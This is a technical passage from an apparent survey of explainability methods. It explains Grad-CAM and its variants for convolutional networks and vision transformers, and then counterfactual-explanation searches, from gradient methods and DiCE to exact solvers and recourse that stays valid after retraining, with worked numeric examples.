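Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the usual choice is the last one. Deep layers respond to patterns such as parts of objects, which differ between classes, but their maps are coarse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives typical sizes of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for deep layers and 56 by 56 for shallower ones. The shallower maps show edges and textures in finer detail, but they are noisy and differ less between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers.

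"The last layer" can still be ambiguous. *CASE* (2025) compared two candidate layers at the end of the DenseNet-201 network. For an average class, fewer than 20 feature maps were active in the final convolutional layer, while nearly all were active in the final normalisation layer. The sparse convolutional layer gave more class-specific heat maps. A published heat map is therefore hard to reproduce without knowing the exact layer.

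### A worked example with 2×2 maps

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has two feature maps of four cells each. With no pooling, the final layer multiplies each cell by its own weight and adds up the results. The gradient for a cell is then that cell's weight.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 1, gradient | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
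| Map 2, activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Map 2, gradient | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Grad-CAM, before ReLU | +2 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Gradient × activation | −4 | 0 | 0 | +5 |

The score is 4 × (−1) + 5 × 1 = 1. The average gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 for map 1 and 1 for map 2. Grad-CAM therefore gives the top left cell 0.5 × 4 = +2 and displays it as evidence for the class. But that cell lowers the score by 4, so setting its activation to zero raises the score from 1 to 5.

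The mistake comes from the three cells where map 1 is inactive. Their positive gradients mean that activity there would have raised the class score. These gradients outweigh the negative gradient in the average, even though the cells had no activity in this image.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, raised this objection and proposed a remedy. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell and only then adds up the maps:

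$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, HiResCAM gives −4 and +5, which add up to the score of 1. After ReLU, only the bottom right cell remains visible.

Whether the objection applies depends on how the network ends:

- If the last feature maps go through global average pooling and then one final layer, the gradients are equal within each map. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give identical results at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, three widely used families of networks, as examples.
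- If the last feature maps go straight into one final layer without pooling, as in the 2×2 example, HiResCAM's values add up to the score (apart from a constant). Grad-CAM's values may not.
- If the network ends in several fully connected layers, as VGG does, neither method has a guarantee. The same is true of earlier layers in most networks.

The objection therefore doesn't affect a standard ResNet explained at its last convolutional layer. To make the two methods differ, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling.

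HiResCAM's guarantee is also limited to cells of the last feature maps. A cell that deep in a network usually responds to a much larger area of the image than the square of pixels on which software draws it, so the guarantee covers less than the paper's phrase "the locations the model used" suggests.

Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare the two methods' maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also matched the true outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% compared with 29.1% on the ResNet version. Neither result is evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful map highlights whatever the model used, which may be something other than the object, such as a watermark. Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread a highlight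 across more of the object, which looks better but can hide the model's reliance on such a feature.

### The "counterfactual explanations" in the Grad-CAM paper

The maps that Selvaraju and colleagues call "counterfactual explanations" mark evidence against a class. They come from the same procedure with the sign of the gradient reversed:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}-\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

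In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for instance, the dog may count against "tiger cat".

Reversing the sign of the gradients does not undo the effect of averaging them. In the 2×2 example, the weights become −0.5 and −1, so the top left cell gets −2 and the bottom right cell −5, and ReLU sets both to zero, leaving the map blank. The map should mark the top left cell, because removing its activation raises the score from 1 to 5. Multiplying each activation by its own reversed gradient would give that cell +4.

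Even a correct map of this kind would not be a counterfactual. The paper describes the marked regions as ones that would make the network change its prediction. But if c is the winning class, removing the evidence against it only strengthens the decision. If c is a losing class, removing that evidence may not be enough for c to win, and the method doesn't test whether it is.

### The original experiments

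The first tests of Grad-CAM, in 2016 and 2017, used networks that are now dated. The two best-known results are for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. This produces a sharp picture of edges that looks nearly the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, so the fine lines remain only in the regions that matter for one class.

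In the first test, 43 crowd workers saw explanations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two each explanation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. The Guided Grad-CAM result is almost 17 points higher but still modest, because guessing would be right about half the time.

The second test compared the explanations with occlusion maps, which record how far the score falls when a patch of the image is covered. Averaged over 2,510 images, the rank correlation (1 for the same order of importance, 0 for no relation) was weak for all three methods, at 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for plain Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Almost all of the gain over guided backpropagation therefore came from Grad-CAM's coarse map. On a network that answered questions about pictures,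 the correlations were much higher, at 0.60 for plain Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation. Occlusion is an imperfect reference because the covering patch can itself affect the network, as LIME's grey superpixels can.

Guided Grad-CAM has since lost much of its appeal. Draelos and Carin cite tests that it failed because it still produced convincing pictures after the network's weights were randomised. Plain Grad-CAM passed these tests.

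The most practical of the original experiments used Grad-CAM to find bias in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on similar images but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by gender. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mislabelled some female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors without changing the number of images per class, accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%.

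As with LIME's huskies in the snow, a person could see this crude fault once a picture highlighted it. The heat maps showed only that the face and hair mattered. The researchers had to infer that gender was the reason, and they confirmed it by counting and retraining.

### Variants and the problems they address

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM-style methods. Most of these methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change how they compute the weights, which layer they use or which output they explain.

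If a photograph contains several objects of one class, such as three dogs, Grad-CAM may highlight only one. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an example of three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells respond to an object. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest patch is the brightest in the heatmap and the others are faint.

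Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. If all the later layers are linear or use ReLU, the coefficient for a cell with gradient g works out as

$$\frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}$$

With activations of 1, the three maps get relative weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The largest patch now has less than twice the weight of the smallest, down from 7.5 times.

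Dropping the negative gradients can make the heatmap less accurate. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the simpler change of averaging only positive gradients has much the same effect as Grad-CAM++, and notes that some software already does this under the name "Grad-CAM". In the 2×2 example, that change would raise the weight of map 1 from 0.5 to 0.75 and the top left cell from +2 to +3, further from the true −4.

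**Unreliable gradients.** Saturation affects Grad-CAM's gradients too, and a feature map with a large weight may contribute little. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows an example with three feature maps. The one with the largest weight highlighted the animal's head, but keeping only that region of the image raised the score least. The Score-CAM method measures each map's contribution directly. It enlarges the map, uses it as a mask on the image, runs the masked image through the network, and turns the resulting scores into weights. RISE is similar, but its masks come from a random generator instead of the network.

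Wang and colleagues compared Score-CAM with Grad-CAM and RISE on 2,000 photographs, keeping only the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 47.8% with Grad-CAM and 47.0% with RISE. The test favours Score-CAM because that method chooses its weights in a very similar way. Its weights are also always positive, so it can't show that a feature map counted against the class.

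Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how much the score falls. In the 2×2 example, switching off map 1 raises the score from 1 to 5, so map 1 correctly gets a negative weight. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) switches off groups of maps to find a small set that is enough to keep the decision.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero. This makes shallower layers usable, so LayerCAM can combine their fine detail with the more class-specific maps of deep layers. RefineCAM, from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, uses the deep maps to clean up the shallow ones. Finer maps can still be misleading. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that LayerCAM was the best existing method at pointing to the right object, but that its maps changed little when the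 classifier was randomised.

**Similar classes.** A Grad-CAM map for one bird species may highlight the wings and beak, which many other species share. Finer-CAM explains the difference between two classes' scores, so features that support both tend to cancel out. The map then shows why the network preferred one species to the other. It is still an attribution, like Grad-CAM's negated map.

None of these methods is clearly the best. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found Grad-CAM more faithful than Grad-CAM++ in a small test on 200 images of sign language. Removing the most important pixels first reduced the network's confidence faster with Grad-CAM (an average of 0.081 over the whole removal, against 0.110 with Grad-CAM++), and restoring them first raised confidence faster (0.888 against 0.774). *SVD-Fusion CAM* also reports better faithfulness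 scores for Grad-CAM than for Grad-CAM++, on both medical images and ordinary photographs.

The choice of network may matter as much as the choice of Grad-CAM variant. *CASE* proposes a new method and compares it with Grad-CAM and several variants by measuring how far the network's confidence falls when the highlighted region is removed. On VGG, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM all beat the new method, while Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, there was no significant difference between the new method and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ or Score-CAM. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and one other method on 90 versions of three networks, and found the explanations of ResNet50 and ConvNeXt more faithful than those of VGG16. This fits the HiResCAM analysis, since ResNet50, unlike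 VGG16, pools its feature maps before a single final layer, but the networks also differ in many other ways.

### What access buys and what it costs

The main benefit of white-box access here is speed. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass that stops at the chosen layer.

| Method | What it reads | Work for one heat map |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | Often thousands of forward passes |
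| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM | Feature maps and their gradients | One forward pass and one partial backward pass |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps and outputs | One forward pass per feature map (512 for VGG-16), plus one to obtain the maps |

Grad-CAM uses no random sampling, so the same network, layer and image always give the same map. The user has to choose a layer, but not superpixels or a replacement for deleted parts of the image.

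Grad-CAM's maps are also specific to a class, unlike those of many methods that follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. LIME's explanations are class-specific too, so this is an advantage only over other white-box methods.

Grad-CAM requires the network's weights, software that can compute gradients, and a suitable architecture. Score-CAM does not need gradients, which helps with networks converted to a format that supports only forward passes, but it still needs the feature maps. The architecture requirement has become more restrictive because many image models are no longer convolutional.

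### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 patch tokens. The standard design adds one more, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, each of which uses an operation called attention to update every token with information from all the others. At the end, the classifier uses only the class token.

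This design has no convolutional feature maps, but the 196 patch tokens can be arranged in a 14 by 14 grid, and each position in the list of numbers can play the part of a feature map. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) writes the adapted method as follows, where $A_{ik}$ is number k in the token of patch i and N is the number of patches:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ik}}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{ik}\right)$$

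The formula looks the same as before, but choosing a layer is harder. After the attention step in the last block, the tokens no longer exchange information. If the classifier reads only the class token, later changes to the patch tokens cannot affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The chest X-ray paper takes its activations from the last linear layer of the last block, after that attention step. The formula would fail there with a standard class token, but it can work if the transformer averages the patch tokens before classifying.

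A common solution is to take the activations from a normalisation layer just before the last attention step, as the popular pytorch-grad-cam library does. Another is to use the gradients of the class token as weights for the patch tokens. This avoids the blank map, but it assumes that each entry in a token's vector means the same thing in both kinds of token.

In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count six places in each block that could supply the activations and two ways of computing the weights, which gives 144 possible maps for a standard 12-block transformer. They computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier that the network had labelled correctly. Some concentrated on the dog, others on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one. Since attention mixes information from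 the whole image, a token deep in the network may also carry little information about its own patch.

Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a close relative on transformers. For the method, 101 of them (58%) cited only papers about convolutional networks. Only 26 (15%) justified adapting it to transformers or explicitly relied on earlier work that had. Another 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library, and 13 cited no source at all. The audit covers a limited set of venues, but it suggests that many published heat maps of transformers can't be reproduced from their descriptions. Researchers can also pick the most convincing of the many possible maps, perhaps without realising it. A usable description has to name the block, the place within it, the source of the gradients and the way of combining them.

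Wall and colleagues do not recommend any one of these maps, and their example does not test faithfulness. Other researchers have designed methods specifically for transformers. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf's method passes shares of the class score back through every layer, including the connections that bypass attention. Eshghi and colleagues consider this better founded than displaying attention weights, because a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the decision. *LeGrad* (2024) uses gradients from many layers rather than one, and also works on transformers that don't classify from a class token. Both methods need access to even more of the network's internals than Grad-CAM does, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf's needs a propagation rule for each type of component.

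## Searching for the smallest change that flips a decision

Unlike Grad-CAM, counterfactual methods produce an altered input and test it on the model. They treat explanation as an optimisation problem, searching for the input nearest to the original that would receive the chosen decision. How they generate the next input to try depends on their access to the model.

### The objective

Training a network usually means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and y′ the desired score, they look for

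$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here f(x′) is the model's score and d measures distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score, the second penalises moving away from the original input, and λ sets the balance between them.

The maximum over λ is infinite unless the score equals y′ exactly, so the formula selects the nearest input with that score. A program can only approximate this. It starts with a modest λ and follows the gradient downhill until the total stops falling. It then raises λ and searches again, repeating until the score is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck at a point where every small move makes the total worse, even though a better answer exists further away, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result.

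### How the distance function changes the answer

In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance test (LSAT), and their race. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The table shows the results for two students with below-average predictions, in the order GPA, LSAT, race.

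| Distance | Values allowed for race | Student with 3.3, 28.0, 1 | Student with 2.7, 18.3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | Any number | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
| Squared differences | 0 or 1 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| Weighted absolute differences | Any number | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |
| Weighted absolute differences | 0 or 1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

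The first row contains meaningless values for race, because the search treats race as a number like any other. Restricting race to 0 or 1 fixes this, but the second student would now need a GPA of 8.4, on a scale that usually stops at about 4. Squared differences count one GPA point the same as one LSAT point, although one GPA point is a much larger gap between students.

The last two rows use a distance that corrects for this:

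$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between people's values and the median value. The distance now measures each change relative to how much that feature usually varies. With this distance, both answers keep the GPA unchanged and raise the LSAT score to a level that students actually reach.

Using a sum of absolute differences, known as L1 distance, also tends to change fewer features. With squared differences, the first small change to any feature adds very little to the distance, so the search spreads the change across many features. With L1 distance, every unit of change to a feature adds the same amount, so the search concentrates on the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance.

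Categorical features are still hard to handle. With one yes-or-no feature, a program can search once for each value and keep the counterfactual closer to the original input, but ten such features would need 1,024 searches.

The first student's counterfactual changes race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it is evidence that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores race. The second student's counterfactual, for example, leaves race unchanged even though it comes from the same network.

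### Why the target must lie past the threshold

Suppose a lender measures each applicant on two scales, a and b, and uses the lower of the two as the score, so f = min(a, b). It approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 3, and the lender refuses. With unweighted L1 distance and a target of 5, the search minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(\min(a,b)-5\bigr)^2 + |a-3| + |b-4|$$

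Raising a from 3 to 4 adds one unit of distance and raises the score by one. After that, a and b have to rise together, so each further unit of score adds two units of distance. If m is their common value, raising it reduces the penalty at a rate of 2λ(5 − m). The search stops when this rate falls to 2, at m = 5 − 1/λ.

| λ | Answer (a, b) | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | 1 | Refused |
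| 10 | (4.9, 4.9) | 2.8 | Refused |
| 100 | (4.99, 4.99) | 2.98 | Refused |

The score stays just below 5 however large λ becomes, so the counterfactual is invalid. The closest valid counterfactual is (5, 5), at distance 3.

Setting the target slightly above the threshold fixes this. With a target of 5.1, the search stops at m = 5.1 − 1/λ, so λ = 10 gives exactly (5, 5). Raising λ further moves the answer needlessly farther from the original input. At λ = 100 it is (5.09, 5.09), at distance 3.18. A program should check the decision after each increase in λ and stop as soon as it flips.

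Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes risk and searched for changes that would give a risk score of 0.5. The three answers they print show the same shortfall, each scoring 0.51. Such an answer would not change the classification of someone who starts above a cut-off of 0.5.

### What gradients save

With white-box access, each step of the search takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many inputs the model has. A program with only black-box access has to estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly (finite differences), which takes d + 1 queries per step for d inputs, including one for the current point. A 500-step search therefore needs 10,500 queries for a model with 20 features, and more than 75 million for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019)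 identifies this growth as a computational bottleneck for the Wachter method on black-box models.

Finite differences can also fail. At (4, 4), raising either a or b alone leaves the lender's score at 4, so both estimated rates are zero and the search stops at an invalid answer. Backpropagation through the formula still passes a gradient to at least one input, so the search can continue.

### Fewer changes, feasible changes and several options

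The nearest counterfactual may be of little use to the person who receives it. It may change a dozen features by small amounts, require something impossible, or offer only one route when the person would have preferred another. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) addresses all three problems with a method called DiCE.

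DiCE searches for k counterfactuals at once, c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>k</sub>, by gradient descent on

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{loss}(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i,x) - \lambda_2\det(K), \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first two terms play the same roles as in the Wachter objective. The third rewards variety through the determinant of K, a matrix of how similar the counterfactuals are to one another. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at distance 1 and 0.94 at distance 3. The reward levels off, so the search gains little from moving two counterfactuals further apart when they already differ a lot.

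Finding varied counterfactuals still requires searching further from the original input. But restarting the search from random points is not a reliable way to get variety. When Mothilal and colleagues requested ten counterfactuals per person from a model trained on bail data, most of the answers from independent random starts were duplicates or invalid.

DiCE also replaces the squared penalty with a hinge loss. If the desired decision is approval and z is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, the loss is max(0, 1 − z). It falls to zero at z = 1, a probability of 0.73, and stays there, so this term doesn't push the counterfactual towards a probability of 1. The built-in margin can still make the suggested change larger than necessary. In the loan model from the first section, the refused applicant needs an income of £40,000 to be approved, but the hinge loss doesn't reach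 zero until £50,000.

Sparsity, meaning a small number of changed features, is difficult to optimize with gradient descent because the count of changed features is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives the search no direction. DiCE instead handles sparsity after the search, by restoring continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

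To keep counterfactuals feasible, users can list the features that may change and set a permitted range for each. In one of DiCE's counterfactuals, the bail model would have granted a defendant bail if he or she had been Caucasian. Holding race constant prevents such useless advice, but it also removes the evidence that race affects the decision. An auditor should therefore let race vary, even if a service that advises applicants holds it constant.

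The original DiCE method needs a differentiable model, but its public software also offers sampling without gradients. This may explain why reviewers disagree about whether to call it model-agnostic.

### GradCFA: counterfactuals and attributions from one search

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) combines all these aims in one objective. It minimises a weighted sum of penalties for missing the target class, moving far from the original input, changing many features, lying far from the training data, and returning counterfactuals that are similar to each other. Users set the weights, and can fix a feature or let it move in only one direction, such as an applicant's age, which can rise but not fall. The method enforces these rules after every gradient step. It also supports models with more than two classes, while DiCE's original formulation assumes two.

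If the search settles on a total above a chosen limit, GradCFA adds random noise to the changed features and searches again. On credit approval data, this raised the average of five quality scores from 0.73 to 0.81, and it helped on two other datasets. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Sanderson and colleagues tuned the settings on the test data. GradCFA's extra aims made its counterfactuals more varied and closer to the training data than the Wachter method's, but also farther from the original, at an average distance of 0.15 against 0.03. The Wachter counterfactuals had an average probability of only 0.56 for the desired class, so many probably lay close to the boundary.

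GradCFA uses the same search to compute an attribution for each feature. At every step, it records the gradient of the model's output with respect to each feature. It then averages each feature's gradients and reports the absolute value of the average. In the lender example, a search from (3, 4) to (5, 5) starts with a gradient of 1 for a and 0 for b. Once a and b are equal, each has a gradient of 0.5. If that happens halfway through the steps, the attributions are 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b.

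This method produces both kinds of explanation with little computation, but the scores depend on the search path as well as the decision. GradCFA starts from random values instead of the original input, and a search that started at (6, 2) would at first assign all the importance to b. The scores also have no sign, so they do not show whether raising a feature helps or hurts.

### Proving that no closer counterfactual exists

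Gradient descent can find a valid counterfactual but can't show that it is the nearest one. Exact methods can show this because they pass the model's whole internal structure to a mathematical solver.

In the lender example, the decision depends only on whether a and b each reach 5, which gives four cases. The lender approves in only one of them, and the nearest point in that case is (5, 5), which proves that no counterfactual is closer.

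Random forests and boosted trees have the same structure on a larger scale. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so the model treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds the same way. But a model with 20 features and 50 thresholds for each has more than 10<sup>34</sup> combinations of intervals, too many to list.

Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, encode the problem for the solver with one variable for each feature's interval and a yes-or-no variable for each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree. The constraints require exactly one leaf per tree, agreement between the leaves and the intervals, and a total score that puts the chosen class ahead by a small margin. To find the smallest distance, the solver keeps the best answer so far, calculates the least possible distance for whole groups of combinations,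 and discards every group that cannot beat that answer. When no groups remain, it has proved that its best answer is the nearest counterfactual.

The new method, CPCF, is practical for medium-sized models. On ten datasets, with forests of 100 trees at most five levels deep, its median time per counterfactual ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for an earlier method based on integer programming. Requiring the answer to resemble the training data raised CPCF's range to 9.3 to 43.4 seconds. The tests went up to 500 trees, or eight levels, with a limit of 15 minutes per search. No type of solver was best throughout. A solver for logical satisfiability was usually faster when each tree cast one vote instead of contributing a score.

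Much of the work can also be done in advance. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) converts a forest into an equivalent set of labelled boxes and indexes them. Searching the index then finds the nearest box with the desired label, usually within milliseconds. The preparation is the bottleneck, because in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the forest.

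Neural networks are harder. Each ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once the solver knows which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to optimise, but the 40 hidden units in the law-school example have about 1.1 trillion on-off patterns. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) reduce the number of patterns to check by searching a small range of inputs first. Within that range, many units are certain to stay on or off, so the solver can ignore the alternatives. If the range contains no counterfactual, the program widens it.

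Mohammadi and colleagues report running times comparable to gradient methods on three tabular datasets, whereas an earlier solver might never finish on a network of 20 neurons. The worst-case running time is still exponential, and good results on small tabular networks may not carry over to networks that classify photographs. Researchers are still trying to speed up the underlying proofs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a related kind of explanation by reusing parts of earlier searches.

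*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) describes the earlier solver. It runs a binary search on distance, testing at each step whether any valid counterfactual exists within that distance. It can handle many kinds of model, but only if the model can be written as a logical formula. That requires white-box access, even though the title calls the method model-agnostic.

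Khouna and colleagues argue that proving a change is the smallest possible is worth the extra effort, because faster approximate methods sometimes recommend changes more than ten times larger than necessary. The errors may also vary between applicants, so that one is advised to make a near-minimal change and another a larger change than they need. An exact method can also prove that no counterfactual exists. For example, if the lender's applicant cannot change b, the score can never exceed 4. A gradient search would fail, and the applicant would not know whether the search or the rules caused the failure.

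However, the guarantee applies only to the chosen distance. Using the unweighted squared distance, a solver could prove that the best counterfactual for the law-school network includes a GPA of 8.4.

### Searching with outputs alone

Several methods don't use gradients, so they also work on tree models and remote services. Growing Spheres, which Thibault Laugel and colleagues published in 2018, draws random points in a sphere around the original input. If any of them gets a different decision, the method shrinks the sphere until none do. It then draws points from successive shells outside the sphere until it finds one with a different decision. It takes the closest such point and resets as many features as it can to their original values while keeping the new decision.

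Sampling random points becomes less efficient as the number of features grows. Suppose the lender records 20 features on similar scales but uses only a and b. The nearest approved point is 2.2 units away in straight-line distance. At 4.5 units, the lender would still approve fewer than one random point in 300, and each approved point would change all 20 features. The restoring step is therefore essential, but it can only remove changes from the point the method happened to find.

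FACE, which Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, chooses its answer from real records. It links similar records into a network, favouring links through regions with plenty of data, and finds the shortest path from the applicant to a record that the model approves. Bodria and colleagues say it aims for "achievable" counterfactuals. The method needs only one prediction per record, which it can reuse for every applicant. But it cannot suggest (5, 5) unless a record has those values, and its answer may reveal another customer's data.

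Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate answers, combine and alter them at random, and retain the best. *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2023) uses one to minimise L1 distance plus a penalty for each changed feature. Gradient descent can't minimise the number of changed features because that count is flat, but a genetic algorithm can because it only compares candidates. It can also easily handle features that can only increase or can't change at all. However, it can't prove that its answer is the nearest, and it may need many queries.

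CFNOW, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) reviews, first finds any change that flips the decision and then reduces its distance from the original input. This suits black-box access because a user who runs out of queries during the second stage still has a valid counterfactual.

### Local minima, ties and unreachable classes

Suppose the lender adds a second route to approval, for anyone with b at 6.5 or above. The score is now the higher of min(a, b) and b − 1.5. The applicant at (3, 4) could qualify by raising b alone to 6.5, a distance of 2.5. But near the starting point only a affects the score, so a gradient search raises a first, then both, and ends near (5, 5), at distance 3. Every small change from there is worse. A random start at (3, 8) would lead to the closer answer.

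Random starts, GradCFA's added noise and genetic algorithms all make a search less likely to get stuck in a local optimum, but only an exact search can determine whether a smaller change would also flip the decision.

The nearest counterfactual may not be unique. If the lender required a + b to reach 9, the applicant could raise a by 2, raise b by 2, or raise each by 1, all at an L1 distance of 2. A solver can prove that no smaller change works, but which of the three it returns may depend on an arbitrary detail of the program. Adding a penalty for each changed feature would rule out the third option but leave the first two tied. The applicant may find one of those much easier than the other, so the lender can show several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, or let the applicant weight each feature by how hard it is to change.

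In models with many classes, some classes are also much harder to reach than others. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five search methods on image networks, trying every possible target class for each image. On handwritten digits, an implementation based on the Wachter method reached the target in 61% of attempts and reached at least one target for 77% of the images. PIECE, which uses a generative model to keep the images realistic, succeeded in only 27% of attempts but reached at least one target for 79% of the images. It succeeded in 57% of attempts to turn a 4 into a 9 but only 9% of attempts to turn a 7 into a 6, so testing only the easy targets would have greatly overstated its success rate.

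Some searches failed because they ran out of time, others because their settings were too restrictive or their code contained errors. Longer time limits would therefore prevent only some of the failures. Kareem and colleagues recommend testing across many target classes. *DECE* (2020) suggests letting the user choose the target or using the class that the model ranks second. The second-ranked class is often easier to reach, but it may not be the outcome the user cares about.

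### Counterfactuals that stop working after retraining

A counterfactual describes one version of a model. Mothilal and colleagues state this as an assumption, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) observes that the classical methods are all designed for fixed trained models. But lenders retrain their models, and an applicant may need a year to follow the advice. If the applicant reaches (5, 5) and the new model approves only at 5.2, the effort is wasted. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on the boundary.

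The simplest remedy is a larger margin. Aiming for (5.3, 5.3) requires a change of size 3.6 instead of 3 and protects the applicant against any threshold up to 5.3. In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed ROAR, a more systematic version that searches for a change that works even for the least favourable model in a range of slightly altered ones. In 2023, Junqi Jiang and colleagues showed how to use a solver to check whether a counterfactual stays valid for every network whose weights lie within given limits. Both approaches depend on a guess about how much the model will change, and the guarantee no longer applies if retraining changes it more than that.

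The applicant's circumstances can change too. Virgolin and Fracaros studied unexpected shifts in the inputs, such as a fall in savings while the applicant is trying to raise them. They found that after such shifts, ordinary counterfactuals often took much more effort to complete, and sometimes became impossible. The extra effort was much smaller when the search accounted for likely shifts. Protecting the features that the applicant was trying to change was easier than protecting those that had to stay the same.

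A lender can also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which needs no new algorithm. An outside adviser with black-box access cannot make that promise or test the advice against altered weights, so must choose a margin without knowing how much the model is likely to change.

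## Keeping counterfactuals realistic and true to the model

The searches in the previous section suit a loan application, where every input means something to the applicant. On a photograph, the same searches usually return an adversarial example, an image that looks identical to the original but gets a different label.

### The nearest image with another label

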